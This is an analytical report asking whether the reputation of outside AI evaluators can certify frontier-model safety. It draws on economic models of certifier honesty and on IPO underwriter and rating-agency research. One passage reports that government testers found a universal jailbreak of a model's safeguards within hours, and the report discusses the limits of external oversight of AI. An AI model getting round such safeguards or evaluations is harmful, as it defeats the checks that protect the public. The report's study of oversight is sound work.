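# Can the reputation of third-party AI evaluators certify that a model is safe?

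## What an outside evaluator's word is meant to guarantee

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. The developers relevant here, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the current limit of what AI can do. Evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), Apollo Research, Transluce and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Governments, customers and the public look to evaluators to learn whether a model is safe enough to build, sell or use, because they have no good way of finding out for themselves.

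Investment banks have long done similar work for companies selling shares to the public for the first time. The bank examines a business that investors cannot inspect themselves and puts its name to the sale. Economists, courts and regulators have spent decades working out when investors were right to trust that name, which is why this report compares banks with AI evaluators.

### Testing, reviewing and working inside

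Most evaluation starts with the model itself. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes four methods. The least resource-intensive is a set of questions that the model answers and a second model marks, using a scheme written by experts. Agent tests give the model software tools and a long task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model or break through its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Automated tests take a few days and the fullest human ones several weeks, so the institute planned to run the longer tests when the shorter ones produced worrying results.

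With all these methods, when an evaluator fails to draw a dangerous ability out of a model, the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. The institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user could.

Evaluators also review the documents in which developers argue that the risks from their models are acceptable, and judge whether the evidence, some of it unpublished, supports the argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, describes several levels of review: rerunning the developer's tests, asking whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and checking the whole chain of reasoning from results to conclusion. It concedes that the documents describe safeguards as designed, which may not be how they work in practice. Sometimes outsiders can do no more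 than review. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its downloadable model gpt-oss could become if a malicious user retrained it, but few organisations outside the big developers could run that experiment. The company therefore asked outsiders to criticise its method instead of repeating the work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others.

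An embedded evaluator goes further by sending staff to work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. Several developers promised this arrangement in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for it because testing only the finished model, shortly before release, misses whatever happens while the company is already using the model internally. Such testing also misses risks in the company's procedures, such as a monitoring system that does not cover every use of the model.

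### Why the public has to take someone's word

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons against developers publishing everything and letting readers judge: some of the information would help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and adds that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway.

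METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much evidence can stay hidden from readers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust its reading of material that nobody outside can see.

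An outside evaluator's statement about a model's safety is what economists call a certification, which others rely on because they cannot check the facts themselves. How much they rely on the evaluator for depends on what it has committed to tell them.

### A measurement, a review and a certificate

Measurements address a narrow question about what a model can do. METR's time-horizon test, for instance, estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Even this estimate involves judgment. When METR (2026) ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that the result depended heavily on how it chose to handle the data. It also disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

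A review assesses whether the developer has made its case, and a developer's conclusion can be right even if its argument is inadequate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR thought the argument inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had come in since the model's release, including METR's own tests, but a reader told only that METR agreed would not know about the problems it found in Anthropic's argument.

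An evaluator who certifies a model states that it is safe enough. To do this honestly, the evaluator has to cover every serious route to harm, test the system in the form people will use, and compare the remaining risk with an agreed limit. This is much more than a measurement or a review requires. The AI Security Institute wrote that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to serve this purpose. More than a year later, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance and judged the upper two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the audited company only at the highest level.

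In April 2026, testers from the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past the model's safeguards on all kinds of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The institute's results were useful, but they applied to an earlier version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word for the version that went on sale.

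In practice, evaluators tend toward issuing certificates, whether they mean to or not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, while finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This verdict covers one category of risk, for particular models, at a particular date, but when quoted without those limits it sounds like a certificate that the models are safe in general.

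### Able to find the truth and willing to tell it

A safety certificate is credible only if the certifier can determine whether the model is safe and will report the answer even when it is unwelcome. Anthropic similarly says that evaluators need expertise and independence.

A little arithmetic shows how the requirements interact. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe and that every safe model passes. Let *a* be the chance that the evaluator detects an unsafe model, and *w* the chance that, having detected it, the evaluator says so. An unsafe model then passes with probability 1 − *aw*, and the share of unsafe models among all those that pass is

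0.1(1 − *aw*) / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *aw*)].

Suppose 10 per cent of models are unsafe before evaluation. If an evaluator catches nine in ten of these and always reports them, about 1 per cent of the models it passes are unsafe. If it reports only half of those it catches, the figure rises to nearly 6 per cent. If it is perfectly honest but catches only three in ten, the figure is about 7 per cent, not far below the original 10. These numbers are invented, but in each case the remaining risk depends on the product *aw*, the chance that the evaluator both catches an unsafe model and reports it. Honesty therefore cannot make up for missing skill or access, and skill does not protect the public if the evaluator keeps quiet.

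Reputation mainly affects how willing a certifier is to give a false pass, which is a favourable verdict that it knows, or would know with proper work, to be unjustified. If a certifier keeps its income, access or influence only while people believe its verdicts, it risks losing them by giving a false pass. Reputation also has some effect on the certifier's ability to judge a model, since fear of embarrassment is a reason to hire good people and check the work. But it cannot supply a test that nobody has invented or a document that the developer will not hand over.

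An evaluator that is unwilling to report bad news can leave it out without lying. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with several developers, METR acknowledged that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the core assessment. METR had also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, and each omission may well have been reasonable. Still, omissions like these all favour the client, and readers can't tell how many there were.

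The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses both requirements. For ability, it demands expert evaluators with the same access as highly privileged employees. For willingness, it bans payment that depends on the findings and calls for protection against retaliation.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their scientific judgment. She wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for readers to reach their own view. She also thinks developers' claims about loss of control are currently too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. Her proposal is attractive where evaluators can follow it, but when a developer redacts most of the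 important evidence, the public must again trust both the evaluator's honesty and its competence.

### How a company first sells its shares

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company, called the issuer, begins by choosing an investment bank as its underwriter. For a medium-sized American IPO, the bank's fee is almost always 7 per cent of the money raised, according to *Equilibrium in the IPO Market*, a survey of the research by Ritter (2011).

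The bank's staff and lawyers then go through the accounts and contracts and question the managers. Their findings inform the prospectus, the document that describes the business to investors. The bank has a reason to be thorough because American law lets investors sue it over false statements in the offering documents, and its main defence is a reasonable investigation.

About three weeks before the sale, investors receive a preliminary prospectus with a price range, say $14 to $16 a share. Managers and bankers visit large investors on a road show, and the bank records how many shares each investor would want. After this process, called bookbuilding, the issuer and the bank set the offer price. Investors normally want more shares at that price than are for sale, and the bank decides who gets them. That discretion later allowed spinning, in which underwriters gave shares in sought-after IPOs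 to executives who could send them business.

Once trading begins, the market sets the price. Ritter's example uses an offer price of $10. Suppose the issuer sells a million shares and keeps $9.30 on each after the fee, or $9.3 million. If the shares close the first day at $11.80, the underpricing is 18 per cent, the American average from 1990 to 2010. Investors who received shares at the offer price have gained $1.8 million. The issuer has received $2.5 million less than the stock's market value of $11.8 million, a discount of about 21 per cent.

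In a firm-commitment deal, the underwriter buys the shares from the issuer and resells them, so it risks its own money. Here it would owe the issuer $9.3 million whether or not investors bought the shares. That risk is real but smaller than it sounds, because the underwriter normally commits only after counting the orders.

Underpricing matters for trust because one explanation is that it compensates investors for what they do not know. If so, a bank with a good reputation should be able to sell shares at a smaller discount. Ritter is unconvinced that missing information explains much of the underpricing. He would find such theories plausible if first-day gains averaged 2 or perhaps 5 per cent, and he puts more weight on the explanation that banks profit from pricing shares low and issuers let them.

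### Setting the two trades side by side

| Role | In an IPO | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the private facts and wants approval | Issuer | Developer |
| Looks inside and vouches | Underwriter | Evaluator |
| Relies on the outsider's word | Investors | The public, including governments and customers |
| What the outsider vouches for | The shares are worth roughly the offer price | The model's risk is low enough |
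| What the outsider can lose | Fees, future deals, its own capital, lawsuits | Access, funding, influence |

The two roles are similar enough to compare usefully. In both trades, the party being inspected usually chooses the inspector and usually wants a favorable result.

The comparison with banks is weaker on what each party stands to lose. An evaluator does not buy the model, and some evaluators take no fee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Without a fee, an evaluator has one less reason to favor the developer, but it also has no money at stake in its verdict. Investors can decline to buy from a bank that has cost them money before, whereas members of the public bear the risks of a model whether or not they believe the evaluator.

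The largest difference between banks and evaluators may be how their mistakes come to light. A share price appears on the first day of trading, and people tend to find out within a few years if a company is bad. A model wrongly passed as safe may do no visible harm for a long time, or may do harm that nobody traces back to the evaluator's verdict. Reputation depends on the threat of exposure, and that threat could be much weaker for evaluators than for banks. Banks also had established ways of valuing a company, while evaluators are still inventing ways to assess whether a model is safe.

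The comparison is a hypothesis to be tested. If it holds, an evaluator's word should be worth most when the evaluator has a lot to lose if a false assurance is discovered and little to gain from pleasing the developer. Favours to the people who choose the evaluator should also make its word worth less.

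## Economic models of when a certifier stays honest

Economists often think of a reputation as a bond, something valuable that a firm forfeits if its customers catch it cheating. The idea is at least as old as Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because people had to trust them with precious metals. Since the 1980s economists have built mathematical models of firms that depend on their reputation, and several of these models concern certifiers. In the certifier models, reputation keeps a certifier honest only under certain conditions, but the models differ on some of those conditions, including whether the public is better off with one certifier or several.

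### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a firm whose customers cannot judge its product until they have bought it. No court enforces the firm's promises, and its managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. But if the firm cheats one customer, all the others find out and never forget.

Even this does not keep the firm honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. An honest firm then makes no profit by staying in business, so it loses nothing by cheating everyone once and closing down. It will deliver what it promised only if it earns a continuing profit that cheating would destroy and that is worth more than the one-off gain. Klein and Leffler compare the amount customers pay above cost to "protection money".

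The profit has to depend on the firm's good name. A firm that cheats can still sell its machines, but nobody will buy a sign with a disgraced name on it. Klein and Leffler think this helps explain why firms spend so much on logos and luxurious shops, which show customers how much the owner would lose by cheating.

The same reasoning applies to a certifier. Let *r* be its yearly reputational rent, the income, access or influence that it keeps only while people believe it. Let *d* be its discount factor, the value it puts today on a dollar of rent next year. Its future rent is then worth

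*V* = *dr* + *d*²*r* + *d*³*r* + … = *dr*/(1 − *d*).

Now suppose that a false pass would gain the certifier *b*. There is an exposure probability *q* that the public discovers the false pass and traces it to the certifier, which then loses all its future rent and pays a liability *L* in damages or fines. If the certifier refuses, it keeps *V*. If it agrees, it can expect *b* + (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*. Refusing is at least as good when

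*b* ≤ *q*(*V* + *L*).

The same condition applies to a certifier considering cheating every year, because each false pass puts the same future business at risk.

If a certifier earns a reputational rent of $2 million a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, its future rents are worth $18 million today. Suppose a false pass would bring in $1 million, the exposure probability is 10 per cent and there is no liability. Cheating would then lose the certifier an expected $1.8 million in future rents, more than it would gain, so it stays honest. Cheating pays once the exposure probability drops below about 5.6 per cent. That margin is narrow for an AI evaluator, whose mistakes can be hard to discover.

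The result also depends heavily on how far ahead the certifier looks. If its managers value next year's rent at only half of this year's, future rent is worth just $2 million, and the exposure probability would have to be 50 per cent. The extreme case is a firm whose closing date everyone knows. Klein and Leffler point out that it will cheat in its last year, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for quality that year, which makes the year before effectively the last one, and so on back to the start. This reasoning fails if nobody knows the closing date. An evaluator with a one-off contract is in a similar position to a firm in its last year, unless other developers or governments will judge it by the same verdict.

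### Honest mistakes and spent reputations

Booth and Smith applied the idea of a bond to underwriters in 1986. A company selling shares would like to overcharge the buyers, and since it goes public only once, it has little reputation to lose. An underwriter returns to the same investors with deal after deal, so the company can in effect rent the underwriter's reputation. Investors have no more reason to believe an underwriter than a company unless the underwriter has something at stake, and Fang, a finance scholar at INSEAD, describes this "reputation capital" as a solution to that problem. The argument works only if investors eventually find out that a price was too high.

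In Booth and Smith's account, the bank mainly has to resist overpricing. *Investment Bank Reputation, Information Production, and Financial Intermediation* (Chemmanur and Fulghieri, 1994) adds the temptation to skimp on evaluation. In its model, entrepreneurs can sell shares directly or pay a bank to evaluate the business and report to investors. Strict evaluation is expensive and investors cannot observe it, so they judge the bank by how its earlier share issues turned out. A bank with a good record can sell shares at higher prices and charge higher fees, so it has more to lose from careless work.

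But a record of results is noisy, because even a careful bank will sometimes bring a bad company to market. Chemmanur and Fulghieri (2006) acknowledge in *Benefits of a better image*, a plain-language account of their research, that investors tend to forgive such "honest mistakes" in a bank they think highly of. A very reputable bank may therefore profit from occasionally exploiting its reputation.

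Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of a careful bank's issues fail and 40 per cent of a careless bank's do. If investors are 95 per cent sure that a bank is careful, one failure should lower their confidence to about 83 per cent. If they are only 50 per cent sure, the same failure should lower it to 20 per cent. The admired bank loses much less of its reputation, so the basic condition, which assumes that a certifier loses everything when exposed, overestimates the admired bank's incentive to stay honest. Chemmanur and Fulghieri note that many reputable banks sold shares in internet companies at inflated prices during the bubble without permanent damage to their names. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, did not recover, but it had faced accusations of outright malfeasance.

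Research on credit rating agencies reaches the most pessimistic conclusion about good reputations. These agencies grade bonds and similar investments by their risk of default, and the issuers pay them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies argued that they would never have been deliberately lax because their reputations were at stake. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests this argument in a model and finds that it holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency is lax some of the time, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes the pattern as a cycle in which an agency earns trust with accurate ratings and then exploits that trust by issuing inflated ones.

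The models differ on whether a better reputation makes a certifier more or less careful, probably in part because they differ on what the certifier gains by cheating. A lazy bank saves the cost of a proper investigation, and that saving need not grow as the bank's reputation improves. A rating agency that sells favourable ratings can charge more for them when investors trust it, so trust increases *b* as well as *V*. If an AI evaluator would likewise gain more from cheating as trust in it grew, a long clean record is less reassuring than it looks, because an evaluator that plans to cheat later would also want one.

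### How much a certifier has to earn

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) derives the conditions under which a certifier refuses bribes. In the model, a new producer arrives each period with one product. Its quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and buyers would pay that amount if they knew it. The certifier can measure quality perfectly and publish the result for a fee. Or it can offer to declare the product perfect without testing it, in return for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and if the certificate was false, they never trust the certifier again. In the basic condition, this corresponds to an exposure probability of 1 and no liability.

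In the simplest version, testing costs nothing and the most profitable fee is 0.25. Producers with quality above 0.5 buy a certificate, so the certifier earns 0.125 per period on average. The other producers sell without one at 0.25, the average quality of uncertified products. Any of them would pay up to 0.75 to have its product declared perfect. That side payment equals six periods of honest income, so the certifier refuses it only if its discount factor is at least 6/7, or about 0.857.

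Strausz shows that an honest certifier may have to charge more than the most profitable fee. Raising the fee slightly above that level hardly changes the certifier's profit, but fewer producers get certified, so the average quality and price of uncertified products rise. Their makers then have less to gain from a false certificate and will pay less for one. In the simplest version of the model, though, the effect is tiny. The best fee for keeping the certifier honest is about 0.29, and it lowers the required discount factor only from 0.857 to 0.854. Klein and Leffler made the more important point that as the fee approaches the cost of testing, the certifier has less and less future profit to lose, until no amount of patience will keep it honest.

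Honesty is also easier to sustain when side payments take the form of favours rather than cash, because a favour is usually worth less to the certifier than it costs the client. If each dollar spent on favours is worth only 50 cents to the certifier, the required discount factor at a fee of 0.25 falls to 0.75. Strausz gives the example of Andersen, which allegedly received lucrative extra business from Enron rather than cash.

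A certifier may give false passes simply to save money. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 dubious tests for mad cow disease. According to Strausz, people mainly blamed the laboratory's wish to cut costs, although the producers knew the testing was sloppy.

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act separated auditing from consulting in the United States to reduce auditors' temptation to please clients. Strausz warns that this could make auditors less honest by reducing the future income they stand to lose. Whether he is right depends on who can take the consulting income away. If an auditor would lose it when the public stopped believing its audits, the income is part of *r* and helps to keep the auditor honest, but if a client can withdraw it after an unwelcome audit, it is part of *b* and makes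 the auditor less likely to be honest. An AI evaluator's access to models could likewise be part of *r* or *b*, depending on whether it relies on public trust or the developer's goodwill.

### Telling the truth but not much of it

A certifier can be truthful and still tell the public almost nothing. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that announces in advance what it will charge and what it will reveal, and then keeps to both. In many circumstances, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It still keeps a large share of the gains from trade.

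Suppose that product quality ranges from 0 to 1, as in Strausz's model, and that buyers will pay nothing for an uncertified product because they assume the worst about it. The certifier can then give every applicant the same certificate. Buyers learn nothing about quality from it, so they pay the average, 0.5, for any certified product. Every producer is willing to pay a fee of just under 0.5, because without a certificate its product would sell for nothing. The certifier earns almost 0.5 per period, about four times the 0.125 it would earn by publishing exact results.

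This result depends heavily on buyers being so suspicious, and real certifiers are rarely this uninformative. Still, pass-or-fail certificates are common. *Coarse Grades*, a study of such certificates, points out that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests product safety, typically keeps the exact results confidential. Even a little information can be better than none. In Albano and Lizzeri's model (*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, 2001), sellers choose how good to make their products. A certifier gives them a reason to improve, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers could see everything.

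*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) argues that vague certificates help keep certifiers honest. If certificates give exact results, a bad producer who bribes the certifier can sell a worthless product for 1. If they state only that quality is above 0.5, buyers will pay no more than 0.75, so the producer will offer a smaller bribe. Cotra proposes that AI evaluators publish their evidence, which may make a false pass more valuable but also makes it easier to discover. Since the chance of exposing a false pass is likely to be low to begin with, publishing more seems the better choice wherever confidentiality allows it.

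### Choosing which verdict to publish

Clients can also mislead the public by hiding verdicts they do not like. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, half of all investments are good and never default, and the other half are bad and sometimes default. A rating agency studies an investment, reaches the right answer with a known probability and proposes a rating. The issuer decides whether to pay for the rating only after seeing it. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns money only from favourable ones.

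The agency inflates its ratings when the fee is larger than the value of the reputation it expects to lose. If its analysis is right 80 per cent of the time and bad investments default 10 per cent of the time, an investment it privately thought bad has an 8 per cent chance of defaulting. This is the exposure probability, so the agency compares the fee with 8 per cent of the value of its future business. During a boom, defaults are rare and investors are less careful, so inflated ratings become more likely. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* likewise treats the value of reputation as changing with economic conditions, including fees and the job market for analysts.

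How much harm this does depends on the investors. In the model, some are sophisticated and understand why the agency might exaggerate. Others trust the ratings they see, and when there is no rating, they don't suspect that the issuer has hidden a bad one. Bolton and colleagues describe these trusting investors as people such as pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investments perform. When the agency inflates its ratings, the sophisticated investors stop buying and the trusting ones buy too much, which is worse than having no rating agency.

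Even if every agency is honest, issuers can mislead trusting investors by asking several agencies for ratings and publishing only a favourable one. Suppose again that an agency is right 80 per cent of the time. A bad investment then has a 20 per cent chance of getting a favourable rating from one agency. If agencies make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one approves is 36 per cent with two agencies and 49 per cent with three.

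*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that rating agencies are honest and finds that issuers have more reason to shop around when investments are complex, because honest ratings then differ more. This is worrying for frontier AI, because competent evaluators could easily disagree about a model. METR's work suggests as much, since it warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it handled the data.

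Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating, and that agencies automatically publish every rating an issuer requests. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main agencies that required payment in advance. In the model, paying in advance removes the agency's reason to exaggerate, but an issuer can still hide a bad rating. An agency that already has its money also has less reason to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues want someone to oversee the agencies' methods too.

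### Is one certifier better than several?

The models differ most on the effect of competition. Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, whereas Strausz found that it makes honesty harder to sustain. If two certifiers split the market equally in the simplest version of Strausz's model, each earns 0.0625 per period, but a side payment is still worth 0.75, or twelve periods of honest income instead of six. The discount factor required for honesty therefore rises from 0.857 to 0.923. Strausz concludes that certifiers will compete on price until one serves the whole market at the lowest fee that still keeps it honest, because buyers would not trust a certifier that charged less.

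Bolton and colleagues also prefer one agency to two in most cases, but for a different reason. If both agencies are honest, the second mainly gives the issuer another chance of a favourable rating. Two honest agencies are, however, better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. This situation can arise only when there are few trusting investors, and is more likely when the second rating adds little information. The exception disappears in a two-period version of the model, where the temptation to inflate is the same with one agency as with two.

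The same three economists had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2007 model of banks that recommend their own products to customers. In that model, competition made banks more honest because each needed to stand out.

The models disagree about competition because they make different assumptions about what people can do. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers cannot lie and choose only how much to reveal, and competition can push them to reveal more. Strausz's certifiers can lie, and competition reduces the income that keeps them from doing so. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, competition does harm largely because issuers can hide ratings and some investors do not notice. If the law made every issuer buy a rating from both agencies, neither agency could gain business by exaggerating, and investors would have two opinions instead of one. Bolton and colleagues show that this would be better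 than leaving issuers free to choose.

Strausz's case against competition also assumes that each producer uses at most one certifier and that buyers always discover a false certificate on their own, so a second certifier has no chance to expose the first. These assumptions fit AI badly, because a second evaluator might be the main way anyone would learn that the first had given a model a false pass.

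In the basic example, if a rival halves the certifier's rent to $1 million a year, the certifier's future is worth $9 million instead of $18 million. It will then resist a gain of $1 million only if the probability of exposure is at least 11.1 per cent, up from 5.6. Competition makes the certifier more honest if the rival retests the same models and more than doubles the chance of catching a false pass, but less honest if the rival only takes some of its clients. Having several evaluators test the same model is therefore much more useful than having each evaluator test a different developer's models.

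### From the models to real certifiers

The models can be used to check whether an argument is logically consistent. For instance, a certifier cannot show that it will stay honest just by saying that its reputation is valuable, because the gain from cheating may be larger or the chance of exposure very small. But none of the models can supply these quantities for a real certifier, and meeting a model's condition for honesty does not guarantee honesty. Strausz concedes that his model has other possible outcomes, such as one in which the certifier cheats every second period and everybody expects it to. He sets these aside because they do not fit the public outrage that followed the Enron scandal.

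Whether a certifier stays honest also depends on what people can find out afterwards. Bolton and colleagues assume that when an investment defaults, investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". It would be even more extreme for an AI evaluator. If a model causes harm after a favourable verdict, the evaluator can say that no test for the problem existed at the time or that the developer changed the model later, and this may be true.

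Reputation can also fail to keep a certifier honest when the law requires people to use its certificates. Cole and Cooley, who are more optimistic than most about reputation, present a model in *Rating Agencies* in which it keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. Some distortion remains because issuers need not publish the ratings they buy. Cole and Cooley put more of the blame for bad ratings on regulators who relied on ratings. A bank that must hold highly rated bonds will want a high rating whether or not it believes it, so an agency can lose the public's trust and still keep its customers. Governments that make AI evaluation compulsory could create the same problem if they accept certificates from any evaluator, regardless of the evaluator's record.

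Most of the models also treat the certifier as a single person who cares only about money. Chen, Morrison and Wilhelm (2014), in *Investment Bank Reputation and “Star” Cultures*, model the bank and its bankers separately. Talented newcomers want to show what they can do, even when this is not in the client's interest, and the bank's reputation depends on restraining them. Similarly, an evaluator's employee who hopes to work for the developer next year might care little about the evaluator's reputation in ten years.

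Evaluators may have better motives than the certifiers in these economic models, since many of their staff presumably joined because they worry about AI. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* models a certifier of environmental quality that cares about both its revenue and the good of society, and finds that the more weight it puts on revenue, the stronger its incentive to mislead. But outsiders cannot observe that weight.

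A model may correctly predict what will happen but be wrong about why. For much of the twentieth century, American investment banks were partnerships, and the partners could lose their personal wealth if the bank failed. From the 1970s, banks switched to forms of ownership that limited this liability. *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms’ Access to Capital* (Diao, Golubov and Pandes, 2026) used the theories of Booth and Smith and of Chemmanur and Fulghieri to predict that owners who could sell their stakes more easily would care less about the bank's distant future, investigate companies less carefully and lose some of the investors' trust. After the switch, underpricing rose compared with similar banks that had not changed, as one would expect if investors trusted the banks less.

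But the researchers found no evidence that the banks had become careless. The time between announcing a sale and completing it did not get shorter, and the companies were no more likely to do badly in the long run. Instead, the banks had started to take on younger and riskier clients, which could explain the underpricing by itself. The researchers acknowledge that their measures of care are rough. The banks also chose when to switch.

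## Share-price studies of what an underwriter's name was worth

Economic models can show when a bank has reason to protect its reputation, but not whether investors paid more for shares because of that reputation. Since the 1980s, finance researchers have studied this question using the prices of newly issued shares. They had thousands of sales to compare, but there is no such record for AI evaluators.

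### How researchers measure a good name

When banks sell shares, they publish an advertisement called a tombstone, which lists the participating banks in order of importance. *Initial Public Offerings and Underwriter Reputation* (Carter and Manaster, 1990) used these listings to rank underwriters on a scale from 0 to 9, which other researchers have since updated. According to *Why Has IPO Underpricing Changed Over Time?* (Loughran and Ritter, 2004), banks ranked 8 or more are prestigious national firms, and those between 5 and 8 are good regional or specialist firms. Banks below 5 generally sold penny stocks, which are very cheap and often speculative. The American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had charged many of the banks ranked 3 or lower with manipulating prices. A very low rank was therefore a real warning about a bank's honesty, though banks may have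 reached the top ranks through size and connections as much as trust.

Other researchers use market share, the proportion of all IPOs that a bank handles. Dunbar (2000), in *Factors affecting investment bank initial public offering market share*, argues that a bank with more business has more future income to lose, so market share is a rough measure of reputational rent. But market share can change very quickly. Goldman Sachs's share of the money raised in IPOs rose by more than 20 percentage points between 1988 and 1989, and the bank can hardly have become that much more trustworthy in a year. Carter, Dark and Singh (1998) compared the existing measures in *Underwriter Reputation, Initial Returns, and the Long-Run Performance of IPO Stocks* and found that the tombstone ranking had the strongest relation to share performance, both on the first day and over three years.

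### Why a trusted bank should need a smaller discount

Most of the studies treat low underpricing as a sign that investors trust the bank. *Investment Banking, Reputation, and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (Beatty and Ritter, 1986) sets out the reasoning in detail. It starts with an investor who cannot tell good issues from bad ones. Better-informed investors order only the good issues, so those shares run short. The uninformed investor then gets all the shares they order in the bad companies but only a few in the good ones.

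Suppose half of new issues rise 20 per cent on the first day and the other half fall 10 per cent. An uninformed investor orders $100 of a good issue and $100 of a bad one, but receives only $25 of the good one and all of the bad one. The investor gains $5 on the good issue and loses $10 on the bad one, even though the average issue rose 5 per cent. If both offer prices had been 4 per cent lower, the good issue would have risen 25 per cent and the bad one would have fallen 6.25 per cent, so the investor would have broken even. The average first-day gain would then have been more than 9 per cent.

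This discount has to be larger when investors are more uncertain about what a company is worth, so a bank they trust to turn away the worst companies should need a smaller one.

As Booth and Smith pointed out, a company that goes public only once has little reputation of its own to lose. It also can't post a bond against overpricing, because investors see how the shares performed on the day but not how the company expected them to perform. Beatty and Ritter argue that the underwriting bank solves this problem because both sides can punish it. Investors will stop buying from a bank that regularly prices shares too high, and companies will stop hiring one that regularly prices them too low.

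Ritter doubts that missing information explains much underpricing. He points out that a bank that chooses who gets the shares can require investors who want the good issues to buy the others too, which should make most of the discount unnecessary. He also thinks researchers may have confused cause and effect, because a large discount itself creates a shortage of shares. Suppose that applying for shares costs investors 0.1 per cent of the amount they order, in lost interest. If they expect a $10 million issue to rise by 5 per cent, they can order $500 million of shares before the cost uses up the expected profit. If they expect it to rise by 50 per cent, they can order $5 billion, which makes the shortage ten times as severe. On this view, a small discount is weak evidence of how far investors trusted the bank.

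### Did banks that mispriced shares lose business?

Beatty and Ritter tested their argument on 1,028 American companies that went public between 1977 and 1982. They first estimated a normal first-day gain for each issue from two rough signs of risk: a small amount of money raised, and a long list of planned uses for it. Long lists suggested risk because the SEC made speculative companies give more detail. The two signs explained only 7 per cent of the variation in first-day gains. Beatty and Ritter thought the figure should be low, because if anyone could predict the gains accurately, uninformed investors would have no disadvantage to be compensated for.

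They then took the 49 banks that had handled at least four IPOs by March 1981 and measured how far each bank's average was from normal. Over the next 21 months, the combined market share of the 24 banks furthest from normal fell by almost half, from 46.6 to 24.5 per cent. The share of the other 25 fell by less than a quarter, from 27.2 to 21.0 per cent. Five of the 24 went out of business, compared with one of the 25. Beatty and Ritter call the relation noisy, and a group of 24 chosen at random from the 49 would have included at least five of the six closures about 9 per cent of the time.

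Another reason for caution is that shares in natural-resource companies boomed from January 1980 to March 1981, during the period for which Beatty and Ritter measured how well the banks priced. A bank that specialised in such companies would have had enormous first-day gains and then lost business when the boom ended, even if no client left because of those gains. Dunbar credits the general objection, that market shares move when the market changes, to the economist Seha Tinic.

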